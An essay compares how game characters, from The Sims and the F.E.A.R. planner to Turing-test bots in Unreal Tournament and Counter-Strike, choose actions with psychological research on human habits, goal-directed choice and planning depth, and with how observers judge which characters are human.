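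David Graham, lead AI programmer for the original release of *The Sims 4*, said in PC Gamer's *Sims don't plan anything, says former Sims 4 developer* that Sims are designed not to plan, although he had always wanted them to approach their lives more thoughtfully. Even without planning, they could be too competent. Will Wright, who designed the original game, recalled in PC Gamer's *Will Wright says the original Sims AI was actually too good* that almost anything a player did in early versions was worse than leaving the Sims alone. The developers therefore made each Sim pick at random from its top few options.

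### The planner in F.E.A.R.

The soldiers in *F.E.A.R.* (2005) also run on a finite-state machine, but it has only three states. Goto moves a character to a destination, Animate plays an animation, and the third is a specialised form of Animate. Orkin reasoned that game characters only ever move and play animations. A soldier who takes cover, for example, moves to a position and plays a ducking animation. A planner does the hard part, which is determining when to switch states, where to go and which animation to play.

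A developer gives each character a set of goals, only one of which is active at a time. When the character's sensors detect a significant change, the program activates the goal that now has the highest priority. A goal is a condition that the planner has to make true. KillEnemy, for instance, requires a symbol called TargetIsDead to have the value "true". Each action has listed requirements, called preconditions, and makes changes, called effects.

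The planner could search forwards by trying actions from the present situation until some combination reached the goal. For the unarmed character who needs to start a generator before he can use a laser, Orkin noted that this would take an exhaustive search. Working backwards from the goal is faster. His worked example has a character whose weapon is unloaded and still in its holster:

1. TargetIsDead is false and has to be true. The action Attack would make it true.
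2. Attack requires a loaded weapon, so the program adds this to its list of conditions. LoadWeapon would satisfy it.
3. LoadWeapon requires the weapon to be in the character's hand. DrawWeapon would satisfy that.
4. DrawWeapon has no preconditions, so the plan is complete.

The character then carries out the actions in reverse order, drawing the weapon, loading it and attacking. If the weapon is already loaded, the same search returns only Attack.

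This also made it easier to add new behaviour. To have characters turn on lights in dark rooms, a developer could add an action that switches on a light and make a lit destination a precondition for moving. Every plan that involved moving to a dark room would then include switching on the light.

### Why the soldier takes cover

Often more than one plan would work, and the planner uses A* to choose between them. The points in the network are now possible states of the world, and actions lead from one to the next. For each unfinished plan, A* adds the weights assigned to its actions so far to an estimate of what remains. In *F.E.A.R.*, that estimate is the number of conditions still to satisfy. A* extends the plan with the lowest total first.

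Orkin gave the example of a soldier with a loaded weapon and two ways to make TargetIsDead true. Attack can run immediately. AttackFromCover also requires the soldier to be at a place that offers cover. If every action costs 1, the totals are:

- Attack: 1 + 0 = 1
- AttackFromCover: 1 + 1 = 2

The search returns Attack, and the soldier shoots from where he stands. The developers wanted him to look more intelligent, so they raised the cost of Attack to 5 and left the others at 1. Attack now has a total of 5, while AttackFromCover still has 2, so the program extends that plan first. It adds GotoNode, which moves the soldier to cover. The finished plan has a total cost of 1 + 1 = 2 and no conditions left to satisfy. This is less than 5, so the soldier takes cover before he fires. If there is no cover he can use, Attack is still available.

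The program does compare two courses of action here, but the 5 expresses a preference the developers chose, not a measurement of the danger of standing in the open. The planner has no estimate of how likely the soldier is to be hit, and any value above 2 would have produced the same choice in this example.

The planner cannot look for cover itself, because it has to finish planning within a single frame of the game. A separate sensor looks for suitable positions three times a second and stores them for the planner to use.

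### The blocked door, round by round

The scene at the office door involves several searches. In Orkin's most detailed account, it goes like this:

1. A soldier sees an enemy in the office, and KillEnemy becomes the active goal. The plan is GotoTarget, then Attack. When the player blocks the door, the path becomes invalid, and GotoTarget with it.
2. The program re-evaluates the goals and selects TraverseLink, which means getting through the connection that contains the door. The plan is a single action, TraverseBlockedDoor, and the soldier kicks the door. It stays shut, and a piece of code attached to the action records this in the soldier's memory.
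3. Since the memory now shows that the door is impassable, TraverseLink is no longer relevant and KillEnemy takes over again. The plan is once more GotoTarget, then Attack. But the route search now avoids the door and finds a path round the side of the building.
4. That path leads through a window, which is also a connection to get through. TraverseLink becomes active again, the soldier dives through the glass, and he attacks.

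The plan in the third round is the same as in the first. The route search, not the planner, found the detour, and the guard with three states could have a route search too. The planner supplied the kick and the dive, the priority system switched between goals, and the memory kept the soldier from going back to the door. The planner's code alone does not explain why the soldier used the window.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote

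Orkin showed how much a character's list of actions matters by placing different characters in the same level with the same two goals, Patrol and KillEnemy. A soldier patrolled a warehouse until he saw the player, then opened fire. An assassin ran through it using a cloaking device, stuck to a wall, and jumped down to attack the player with his fists. A rat only patrolled the floor, because none of its actions could kill the player and the planner found no plan for that goal. Keeping goals separate from actions also helped the developers late in the project, when they created flying drones by combining a ghost's actions for moving through the air with a soldier's actions for shooting.

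The combinations sometimes surprised the developers. Soldiers near an incoming grenade ran away or crouched, as intended. But soldiers outside the blast radius turned their heads to watch it land, and Orkin wrote that nobody had deliberately implemented this. The distant soldiers' active goal was to escape danger. The two actions meant for that goal were invalid at that distance, so the planner chose the next best action that would set the symbol DisturbanceExists to false. This was LookAtDisturbance, which the developers had intended for suspicious noises.

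In the planner, looking at a grenade and running away from it have the same listed effect, which is to get rid of the disturbance. The surprising behaviour, which looks like curiosity or caution, came from a search over this very crude description of the world.

The soldiers also seemed to flank the player, though Orkin admitted that the game contained no code for complex squad manoeuvres. A simple routine outside the planner ordered soldiers to move to cover closer to the player, and if walls blocked the way, their routes brought them in from the sides. The order was added to each soldier's goals, and he could abandon it to run from a grenade.

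### How much planning took place

The door and the grenade are striking examples that a developer chose to show what his system could do. Jacopin (2014), in *Game AI Planning Analytics*, measured what the planner did in ordinary play. He altered the game's released code to record every plan, then sampled about three hours and 45 minutes of his own sessions. He had to learn not to kill everyone as soon as he rushed into a room, because that left the planner no chance to produce plans worth recording.

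The logs contained 6,679 plans, and most were only one or two actions long. More than a third of the plans, 2,355, consisted of the same two actions, going to a spot and using an object there. Half of the 55 recorded actions occurred at most 22 times each. The planner also produced 393 plans for one rat, many of them long after the player had left it behind in a tunnel.

Jacopin found no clear relation between an action's cost and how often characters used it. This is consistent with the example of taking cover, because costs matter only when several plans would satisfy the same goal. His logs also left out the goals, so we can't tell from them how often a character replanned for the same goal, as the soldier did at the door. But the logs do suggest that dramatic planning was a small part of the planner's work. Jacopin asked whether a game should store the plans that keep recurring instead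 of searching for them each time.

### What the planner cannot change

The planner can combine actions in ways that no developer listed, but a character never gains a new goal or action during the game. Orkin's paper lists 36 actions and the 17 symbols that describe the world. A character also never learns that an action's listed effect is wrong, so soldiers would keep looking at grenades even if doing so got them killed.

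The symbols also limit what a plan can be about. TargetIsDead does not specify the target. Another part of the program picks one enemy and one weapon, and the planner considers only those. In an early prototype, the developers tried to allow conditions about several named characters, such as Bob being at one position and Joe at another, but the search became too slow. A soldier therefore cannot make a plan that depends on where two comrades are standing.

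One character can combine several designs, so the table covers the part of the program that selects actions and leaves out how the character finds routes.

| Design | Options | Prediction | Comparison | Replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-state machine | The transitions listed for the current state | None | None during play; the author wrote the rules | None; it follows the next rule that applies |
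| Behaviour tree | Behaviours in an order the author set | None; it tests what can run now | None during play; the author ranked the behaviours | None; it runs the tree again and may take another branch |
| Utility scoring, as in *The Sims* | Every behaviour that nearby or distant objects offer | An advertised payoff for the next action only | Scores computed from current needs and distance | None; it scores single actions again |
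| Planner, as in *F.E.A.R.* | Sequences built from a fixed list of actions | The listed effects of each action, in 17 symbols | Total cost, using costs the developers set | Yes; it searches again when a plan fails or the active goal changes |

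## How people pick their actions

People have no source code to read, so psychologists study how they choose actions mainly through behaviour, with some help from brain scans. Many of their experiments distinguish between goal-directed and habitual actions. A goal-directed action depends on how much the person currently values its result, while a familiar situation can trigger a habitual action even if the person no longer wants the result. The player who runs to the window on her fiftieth attempt could be pursuing a goal or following a habit, and her route would look the same.

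### Making a reward unwanted

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food pellets seems to be working for the food. But the sight of the lever may simply set off a movement that has paid in the past. The psychologists Adams and Dickinson developed a way to separate the two, called outcome devaluation. As de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, it goes like this:

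1. The rat learns that pressing the lever earns pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets unwanted, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea.
3. The rat returns to the lever, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

The experimenter withholds the pellets in the last step because the rat could otherwise learn to press less from each disappointing pellet. Without them, the rat has to combine its existing knowledge that pressing produces pellets with how little it now wants them.

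After moderate training, rats press a lever less for a food they no longer want than for one they still want, but after extensive training they keep pressing for the unwanted food. The rat has changed from acting somewhat like the planning guard to acting somewhat like the scripted one, though an observer who saw only the training would have no reason to suspect the change.

Researchers have adapted the test for people. *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review, describes an experiment in which Valentin and colleagues taught participants two actions that produced two different foods. The participants then ate one of the foods until they wanted no more of it. In a later test where neither action produced food, they favoured the action that had produced the other food. The participants had received moderate training, and their choices matched those of moderately trained rats.

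In *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, Tricomi, Balleine and O’Doherty (2009) tested whether more training would turn an action into a habit. They trained 31 people, some for one day and the rest for three. An abstract pattern on a screen showed which snack was available, M&Ms or Fritos (corn chips), and the participants pressed a key to earn it. They then ate their fill of one snack. Those who had trained for three days went on pressing for the snack they no longer wanted, and were less affected by having eaten their fill than those who had trained for one. Activity in the posterior putamen, a region deep in the brain, rose as training went on. When de Wit and colleagues reviewed the field in 2018, this was still the only experiment in which extra practice had made people's behaviour habitual in this sense.

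### Five attempts to train a habit

Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce the same effect. In each experiment, they had participants practise a response, made one of its outcomes worthless, and then tested, without feedback, whether the participants stopped responding.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Less training | More training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 74 | Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
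| 1B | 72 | Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| 2 | 43 | Press a key to earn coins | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| 3A | 64 | Press a key to earn snacks | 1,897 presses on average | 8,642 presses on average |
| 3B | 51 | Press a key to earn snacks | 2,105 presses on average | 11,407 presses on average |

In the shock experiment, a white shape on the left of the screen meant that a shock to the left wrist would follow unless the participant pressed the left pedal. After training, the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the participant they had done so. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by an average of 74%, and responses to the signal for the other wrist fell by 2%. Extra training did not significantly change this pattern.

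The noise experiment gave similar figures, though the effect of training came close to statistical significance (p = 0.062). Contrary to the habit theory's prediction, the effect did not grow with practice. People who had completed 96 trials per signal adjusted about as well as those who had completed four.

In the coin experiment, the researchers invented a stock market crash that made two of four currencies worthless. Participants now lost points if they pressed for a worthless coin, and each signal lasted one second to leave little time for thought. They did as well with signals they had practised for three days as with those they had practised for one day.

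The last two experiments, in New York and Amsterdam, closely copied the one by Tricomi and colleagues. In each city, both groups pressed less for the snack they had just eaten too much of, and thousands of extra presses did not change this. The researchers calculated that the results were nearly four times as likely if training had no effect on flexibility as if it had one. The Amsterdam participants then did a faster round, in which each pattern appeared for 0.8 seconds and they were supposed to press only for the snack they preferred. They pressed about 22 times out of 27 for that snack and fewer than three times out of 27 for the other.

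In all five experiments by De Wit and colleagues, participants made some responses for outcomes they no longer valued. They made more of these responses in the snack experiments, but the number did not depend on how long they had trained. De Wit and colleagues did not conclude that people have no habits. Three days of training may be too short. The researchers mention a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit, with a range from 18 to 254.

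Another possible explanation is a difference in the instructions. Participants in both replications were reminded every day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more of a snack, while those in the original experiment heard this only on the first day. The original one-day group was therefore tested on the day it heard the instruction and the three-day group two days later, so the groups may have differed in how well they remembered it. The researchers suspected that this was a minor detail. They also noted that the original participants had lain in a noisy and probably stressful brain scanner, which could have strengthened their habits.

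People may also form a habit and then override it. Earlier research found that patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who feel driven to repeat certain acts, kept trying to avoid a shock after it was disconnected more than healthy people did, but only after long training. Perhaps both groups had acquired the habit and only the healthy people could suppress it. The devaluation test alone cannot distinguish a strong habit from weak control over an ordinary one, because either could make someone keep pressing.

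Some later attempts to induce habits in people have worked. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* trained people through a game on their phones instead of in a laboratory, and found that longer training reduced sensitivity to devaluation. The most engaged players, who got more practice and more rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed, which is hard to explain if repetition alone makes a habit. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responding after one session of about an hour. But the researchers had to exclude about half the participants in one version and about 30% in another, and they have not yet shown that their task measures the same thing as other habit tasks or that it reflects habits in daily life.

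People in these experiments usually stop pressing when the reward loses its value, in some cases after repeating the action more than ten thousand times. A game character with a stored response for the pattern on the screen would have kept pressing.

### A learner with a world model and a learner without one

An experimenter can make a snack unwanted only once or twice in a session. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task, now usually called the two-step task, that gives evidence on every trial.

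On each trial, the participant chooses between two Tibetan characters, used as meaningless labels and called left and right here. The left one leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and the right one does the reverse. Each screen offers two further options, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drift slowly during the experiment, so the participant always has something to learn.

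Suppose she picks left, lands on the blue screen even though left usually leads elsewhere, and wins. A model-free learner, which only repeats choices that were rewarded, will now be more likely to pick left. A model-based learner has a world model, here the knowledge of which character usually leads to which screen. It will be more likely to pick right, because the win shows that the blue screen is worth reaching and right usually leads there.

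*Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* gives the formula for the model-based learner. The value of a first choice is the probability of each screen multiplied by the value of the best option on that screen, added together. If the best pink option pays with an estimated probability of 0.6 and the best blue option with 0.3, the values are:

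- Left: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51
- Right: 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.39

Now let the win on the blue screen raise the blue estimate to 0.7, an exaggerated jump that makes the effect easy to see:

- Left: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.63
- Right: 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.67

Both values have gone up, but right has overtaken left, although the participant won after choosing left. The learners therefore make different predictions about whether she will repeat her first choice on the next trial:

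| What happened on the last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, reward | More likely to repeat | More likely to repeat |
| Usual screen, no reward | Less likely to repeat | Less likely to repeat |
| Unusual screen, reward | More likely to repeat | Less likely to repeat |
| Unusual screen, no reward | Less likely to repeat | More likely to repeat |

Seventeen people each did 201 trials, and their choices showed signs of both model-free and model-based learning. They tended to repeat a choice that had led to a reward, as a model-free learner would, but this tendency also depended on whether the choice had led to its usual screen, which only a model-based learner would take into account. The reward effect was clearly positive in 14 of the 17 people and the model-based effect in 10, including 7 who showed both.

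Daw and colleagues then fitted a combined model, in which people choose based on a weighted average of each option's model-free and model-based values. The median weights were 61% for the model-free value and 39% for the model-based value. Both values affect every first choice in this model, so the 61% is not the share of choices that people made out of habit.

In the brain scans, too, Daw and colleagues found model-free and model-based learning together rather than in two separate systems. Traces of both appeared in the ventral striatum, where activity follows the difference between the reward a person expects and the reward she gets. Most researchers had assumed that this expectation came from model-free learning. People whose choices were more model-based also had more model-based signals in this region.

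There are several reasons to be careful with the 61 and the 39. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* points out that the original task gave people little incentive to use a world model. The weights may therefore reflect how much effort people thought the task deserved rather than how well they can plan. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* examines how changes to the task alter what each learner should do, so the table above may not hold for a modified task. People may also learn a sequence of actions as a unit and repeat it whole, a possibility that *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* considers.

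A participant's world model could also be wrong. Suppose she believes that an unusual screen means the connections have switched. After she picks left, lands on blue and wins, she concludes that left now leads to blue and picks left again. If she doesn't win, she avoids left because she thinks it leads to a bad screen. Her choices match the model-free column of the table exactly, even though she worked out each one from a model. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to check what participants believe about the task.

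Model-free learning and habit are also probably not the same thing, although many researchers have treated them as equivalent. De Wit and colleagues describe two studies that gave people both the two-step task and a devaluation test. People who were more model-based on the two-step task also adjusted better in the devaluation test, but model-free scores did not predict who would keep responding for a worthless outcome. In an exploratory analysis, the phone study even found that model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour.

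### How far ahead people look

The two-step task requires a person to think only one move past her first choice. Researchers use board games to estimate how much further ahead people can think. One of these games is a version of four-in-a-row played on a four-by-nine board.

Researchers can't watch a player's thoughts, so they build a program that searches ahead and adjust it until it plays as people do. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses such a program, called the Expert Gamer, which is based on an earlier model of people who had played for hours. On each round of its search, the program picks a board position it has already reached, considers every legal move from there, estimates how good each one is, and passes the results back to the earlier positions. With 636 rounds, the average that the earlier research estimated from human play, it searches about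 five moves ahead.

The depth of five comes from a program that imitates the players, so it is an estimate of how far ahead they plan, not a count of moves they reported considering. It also describes people with hours of practice at one game. For people thinking about a game they have never played, the same research proposes a model called the Intuitive Gamer, which judges positions more simply and searches less deeply.

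*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* measures planning with puzzles that require a certain amount of foresight. On a phone, participants trace a path through a grid to collect all the "gems" without visiting any point twice. Always heading for the nearest gem solves some puzzles but leads to a dead end in others. For example, if the nearest gem is at the end of a short side branch and all the others lie in the opposite direction, a player who fetches it first cannot get back. The hardest puzzles require people to plan the next eight gems together. The paper shows one participant's solution to a puzzle that requires planning five.

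These depths are modest for a computer, but most of the plans that Jacopin logged in *F.E.A.R.* were shorter, with only one or two actions. Search depth does not measure how rich the predictions are, though, and the human player at the office door expected things that the planner has no symbol for.

### Options that never come to mind

Salamon's could/would/should algorithm begins with a list of possible actions. A game developer writes that list for a character, but a person at a closed door has no such list and could do countless things, such as singing to the fugitive or taking off her shoes. She considers almost none of them. If she had to evaluate each one before rejecting it, she would never get to the window.

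Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, reviewed research from across cognitive science on how people narrow down the actions they consider. They found that, by default, people consider actions that are both likely to occur and generally valuable. They propose that the mind is biased towards generally useful actions because this makes decisions manageable, letting people reserve careful comparison for a few candidates that are probably worth it.

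If they are right, an action that usually works badly may not come to mind on the one occasion when it would be best. A person may compare her options carefully and still miss the best one, as the planning guard does if a developer leaves climbing out of its list. Unlike the guard's list, her list can grow, for instance when someone suggests another possibility.

People may also start evaluating options before they compare them. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* argues that options usually come to mind already carrying some value. It distinguishes the pleasure of doing something from its usefulness for a particular goal. Many people enjoy yoga and find it makes them more flexible, so it may strike them as a good idea before they have compared it with anything.

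This partly supports Silas Barta's objection that people rarely weigh several responses as the algorithm requires. When only one option comes to mind and it already feels right, a person may have nothing to compare it with. Still, some process has selected that option from a huge number of others, based on general value according to Phillips and colleagues. That process does more than the scripted guard's program does when it detects a closed door, but it doesn't calculate what would happen on this occasion.

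### Habits in an ordinary week

Laboratory tasks can't show how often people act on habit at home or at work. In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) studied this by asking 105 people in the United Kingdom and Australia to report, six times a day for a week, what they were doing. The participants also rated how habitual each activity was and whether they had intended it.

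The researchers distinguished two ways habit can be involved in an action. In habitual instigation, a cue leads the person to start the action, as when a notification makes someone reach for the phone. In habitual execution, the person performs the action smoothly and without much thought, whether or not habit led them to start it. For example, someone may decide after long reflection to drive to her sister's house, then change gear by habit on the way.

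Of the activities people reported, 65% were started out of habit, 88% were carried out habitually, and 76% matched what the person intended. People started exercise out of habit more often than other activities, but carried it out less automatically.

The news site Earth.com covered *Life on autopilot* (2025) under a headline saying that habit drives 90% of our daily actions. That figure is close to the one for execution, but the lower figure for instigation is the relevant one for how people pick their actions. For example, a chess player may move her hand to the bishop without thinking about her fingers even though she did not choose the move out of habit.

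In 46% of the 3,755 moments that the study recorded, the activity was both habitual and intended, and in 17% it was habitual but not in line with the person's intentions. Habits in this sample therefore mostly led people to do what they meant to do anyway. If 76% of the activities were intended altogether, about 30% were intended without being habitual.

All of this depends on people's reports about themselves, and there is evidence that people are poor judges of their own habits. Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, studied helping behaviour in an online experiment with 809 adults and coffee drinking in the daily lives of 112 American students. In both, the strength of a person's habit predicted behaviour at least as well as inner states such as mood, but people tended to overlook habit when they explained what they had done. For example, a student may say she drank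 coffee because she was tired, when she would have drunk it anyway out of habit.

This suggests the true share of habit could be higher than 65%. Other problems may push the estimate in either direction. Repeatedly asking people what they are doing may make them more reflective, and six questions a day will miss many short habits while catching long activities such as work. The participants also volunteered to log their days for a week, so they may have been more conscientious than most people.

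The diary figures do not show how many of these habits would persist after devaluation. A person who reaches for her phone at every notification may do so automatically and still stop as soon as she learns that all the messages are spam. One field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe is closer to the experiment with the rat and the lever. Researchers gave people stale popcorn in a cinema, and those who said they had a strong habit of eating popcorn there ate more than the others. In a meeting room, habit strength did not predict how much people ate. The popcorn was equally bad in both places, so the familiar setting seems to have influenced people with strong habits more than the taste did.

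### How much of this is choosing

How much of human action counts as choosing depends on how choosing is defined. If it means deciding on an action at the time, without a familiar cue triggering it, the diary study suggests that roughly a third of everyday activities could qualify. Even that share may be too high, because a person can act without a habitual cue and still not compare alternatives. Participants in the study did not report whether they had considered any.

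The share is probably much larger if the test is only whether she would stop once the result became worthless. Participants in de Wit and colleagues' experiments dropped most of their responses when a shock was disconnected or a noise silenced, and even after three days of practice they cut back on snacks they no longer wanted. But these tasks were short and had clear instructions, and participants knew researchers were observing them. The popcorn eaters had years to form their habit, and no one told them they could stop.

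Researchers disagree most about how the two kinds of control fit together. On the traditional view, a habit system and a goal-directed system compete, and practice shifts the balance towards habit. Studies of damaged brain regions in rats and some scans of human brains support this view. The failed training experiments and the mixed signals in the striatum are harder to explain this way. A person may also use both kinds of control in a single action, as when she decides to catch the fugitive and then turns towards the window out of habit.

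## Judging by watching

Players usually can't read a game's code, so they judge its characters by watching them. They may wonder whether a person or a program controls a character, or whether the character follows a script or pursues a goal. In experiments, researchers have mostly asked players to identify the human-controlled character.

### Triangles with motives

People readily see purposes. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed 34 students a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked the students only to write down what happened. One student described the film almost entirely as geometry, though she called the large triangle "he" at the end. The others described living beings, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In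 a typical version, two men fight over a woman, she escapes with one of them, and the other smashes his house in a rage.

The shapes were pieces of cardboard that someone moved a short distance between exposures. They observed nothing, so they didn't even have a policy. The purpose behind their movement belonged to the people moving them, much as the purpose of pushing the door belonged to the scripted guard's author. In one scene the large triangle is at a door that does not open, and every student except the one who described geometry wrote that it was trying to get out. Someone watching the scripted guard at the office door would probably say it was trying to get in.

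Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 students to treat the shapes as people and asked about the shapes' motives. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive or something similar. The students agreed that the two triangles fought but disagreed about why. Half thought two men were fighting over a woman, 11 blamed the large triangle's bullying nature, and one saw a mother punishing her two children for coming home late.

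The agreement seems to have come from simple features of the movement. A sudden impact looked like a blow, and shapes that arrived and left together looked like allies. A third group of 44 watched the film backwards, and all but two still saw human actions, although their stories varied much more. One student saw a prisoner escaping from his executioner. Presumably nobody had arranged the movements to make sense in reverse, so these viewers were making up much of the plot.

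### Soldiers who call for help

A game developer can take advantage of this. In *F.E.A.R.*, where a planner chose each soldier's actions, the last survivor of a squad says that he needs reinforcements. Orkin admitted that no code sends any, but the player soon meets more soldiers further into the level and assumes that his call brought them. A soldier who stays put under fire looks as if he has failed to react, so the developers gave players a reason by having him shout, "I've got nowhere to go!"

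The layout of a level can also make soldiers appear to follow a plan. For example, walls made soldiers on their way to cover seem to flank the player. Orkin explained that a soldier who appears at the player's side after losing his cover may only be going to the one valid cover position he knows about.

The developers attached lines of dialogue to the code by hand, and it took them a lot of trial and error to get soldiers to say the right things at the right times. Orkin describes one failure, in which a soldier asked a comrade for his status after an explosion had blown off the comrade's limbs. A player can learn more about how the game picks its lines from a mistake like that than from a dozen sensible remarks.

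### Bots that seemed more human than people

Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The BotPrize, a competition that began in 2008, adapted the test to the shooter *Unreal Tournament 2004*. Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen describe the rules in *BotPrize 2012 Champion*. People and bots fought each other, and each had a "judging gun" for tagging opponents as human or bot. To win the grand prize, a bot had to be tagged as human in more than half of the tags it received.

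No bot managed this until 2012, when MirrorBot scored 52.2% and UT^2 scored 51.9%. The next best bot scored 36.0%. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012), the human players averaged 40%. On average, then, players who tagged a real person were wrong more often than right.

UT^2's score works out at 14 "human" votes out of 27, and MirrorBot's at 12 out of 23. One changed vote would have put either bot below half. The judges also had to avoid being shot while they judged. *Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which some players concentrated on the game and others on the judging, which made the verdicts unreliable.

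Both winning bots drew on the behaviour of real people. MirrorBot's programmer, Mihai Polceanu, explained in TechRaptor's *Unreal Turing Test BotPrize Teaches Us Advanced NPC Behaviour* that the bot looked for a player who posed no threat, such as one shooting around it rather than at it, and then copied that player's movements in real time. The copying may well have made the bot look to that player like a person trying to communicate.

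UT^2 replayed recordings of how people had moved through the same levels, both to explore and to free itself when it got stuck. Where it had no recording, it used A*. A priority list, similar to a behaviour tree, determined when it fought, chased, collected weapons or did something else. It also fired the judging gun to seem to be judging the others.

For combat, the team used an evolutionary method, in which a program repeatedly varies a controller and keeps the best versions. TechSpot's *Custom UT2004 bots are more human than real-life players* quotes the explanation that a bot evolved only to eliminate enemies would develop perfect aim, "which is not very human-like". The team therefore made the bot's aim worse at long range and during fast movement. Kotaku Australia reported that the winners also programmed their bots to hold grudges, chasing an enemy even when this was not the best choice.

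Poor aim and grudges make a bot look more human but also make it worse at winning. Some bots replay recordings of a person's movements. The person may have been running to a particular room for a reason, but the bot repeats the steps without having that reason.

### Two videos side by side

Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021), in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, removed the fighting, which let the judges concentrate. They showed 60 people pairs of videos in which a character crossed a large game map to a marked spot, and asked which video was more likely to show a human player. The programs had learned the task through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's behaviour to earn a higher score. They gained points for approaching and reaching the spot, and lost a small amount for every step.

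One program received only positions and distances, and the other also received a coarse image of the scene. Judges picked out the human 77% of the time against the first program and 84% against the second. In every pairing of a human with a program, most judges chose correctly.

The judges agreed less when they compared the two programs with each other. In one group, 78% of the choices rated the program with the image as more human-like, and in the other group 62% did. Devlin and colleagues suggested that a judge's opinion of a video might depend on what else she had seen.

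Milani and colleagues repeated the test with judges they recruited online. The median judge picked the human over the same two types of program in five out of six pairs. The researchers then trained a third program that could turn by smaller angles and lost points for swinging the camera, hitting walls and moving slowly. Against this program, the median judge picked the human in three out of six pairs, no better than guessing.

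All three programs took about 12 seconds to reach the spot. The new training changed how human the movement looked but had no noticeable effect on how well the program reached its goal.

The 92 judges in this last study all saw the same six pairs, so the result may depend on those clips. Milani and colleagues asked which character moved more like a human would in the real world, but the judges understood this in different ways. One ruled out a character because a real person would have been badly hurt jumping from that height. Another thought a character was human because it bumped into a wall, as players do when they look away for a moment.

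### What the judges noticed

The judges also explained their choices, and Milani and colleagues analysed 395 of these explanations. The most common reasons were how smoothly the character moved, how it responded to its surroundings, and whether it seemed to know where it was going. Accurate and inaccurate judges mentioned smoothness about equally often, but accurate judges more often took smooth movement as a sign of a human, while inaccurate judges more often took it as a sign of a machine. Jerky movement stops being a useful sign of a machine once a developer trains the program to move smoothly.

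Judges were as certain about the program they could not spot as about the one with positions and distances, which they usually spotted. The median was 2.17 for both, on a scale from 1 (extremely certain) to 5 (extremely uncertain). The comparison is not quite fair, because clips of the program with positions and distances were short, averaging about eight seconds, which may have made judges less sure of themselves. Familiarity with games did not predict accuracy. Milani and colleagues suspected that this was because everyone knows what walking looks like, and that experience would matter more in a full game.

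Durst, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players*, had judges with much more experience. Of their 15 evaluators, nine had reached one of the two highest ranks in *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, though others were novices. The clips showed a practice mode in which one team guards a bomb for 40 seconds while the other tries to defuse it. For each of eight rounds, the evaluators watched four unlabelled versions from above and ranked them by how human the movement seemed. This is the order that emerged from their 120 rankings:

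1. Recorded movement of professional players.
2. A model trained to imitate 123 hours of professional play.
3. A program that a skilled player had written by hand over several months.
4. The bots that came with the game.

The evaluators' comments suggest how they recognized the programs. Experts found the hand-written program too rigid, and maps of 1,430 rounds show it keeping to a few fixed paths in places where the professionals varied theirs. The experts praised the trained model for "trading", which means killing an opponent who is busy fighting a teammate, but they also saw its characters jitter back and forth and recheck areas already cleared.

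The characters probably recheck corners because the model has no record of their earlier positions. Roughly eight times a second, it picks a movement for each character based only on the current state of the game. Durst and colleagues left out the earlier positions because including them made the characters move less like the professionals.

The trading is harder to interpret because the model could have learned what looks like a plan between two teammates without planning anything. Its training rewarded it for matching what professionals did, not for winning, and its designers gave it no step for comparing the results of different moves. They wanted to reproduce the effect of human decisions without modelling the steps that led to them. An expert who recognises a good trade is therefore recognising behaviour that the model could have copied from professionals.

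### Which cues to trust

Several cues that impress observers have other explanations that are at least as likely:

| What the observer sees | What else could produce it |
|---|---|
| A character announces what it wants | A developer attached the line to that situation |
| Movement is smooth | Training penalised jerky movement |
| A character misses shots or holds a grudge | Developers limited its skill to make it look human |
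| A character responds to the player's own movements | The program is copying them |
| Teammates attack from two sides | Walls shaped their separate routes, or a model is imitating real teams |

An observer can often learn more from a character's mistakes than from its successes, especially if the mistakes show that the program lacks a fact any person would have. If a soldier asks a limbless man how he is doing, the program is picking lines without checking the man's condition. Repetition over many rounds is also evidence of a script, since a scripted character tends to take the same path each time. But a human player on her fiftieth run may do so too, and a developer can add random variation to a script. A detour around an obstacle is better evidence of a goal, particularly if the developer is unlikely to have foreseen the obstacle, though that detour may still have been scripted.

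Looking human does not show that a character is pursuing a goal. Heider and Simmel's students saw goals in shapes that nobody could mistake for people. In the BotPrize, the human players wanted to win, yet they got fewer votes for being human than the two best bots did. A bot with perfect aim would have been better at eliminating enemies than UT^2 was, but would have looked less human. The same distinction applies when people rate how believable a character run by a language model is.

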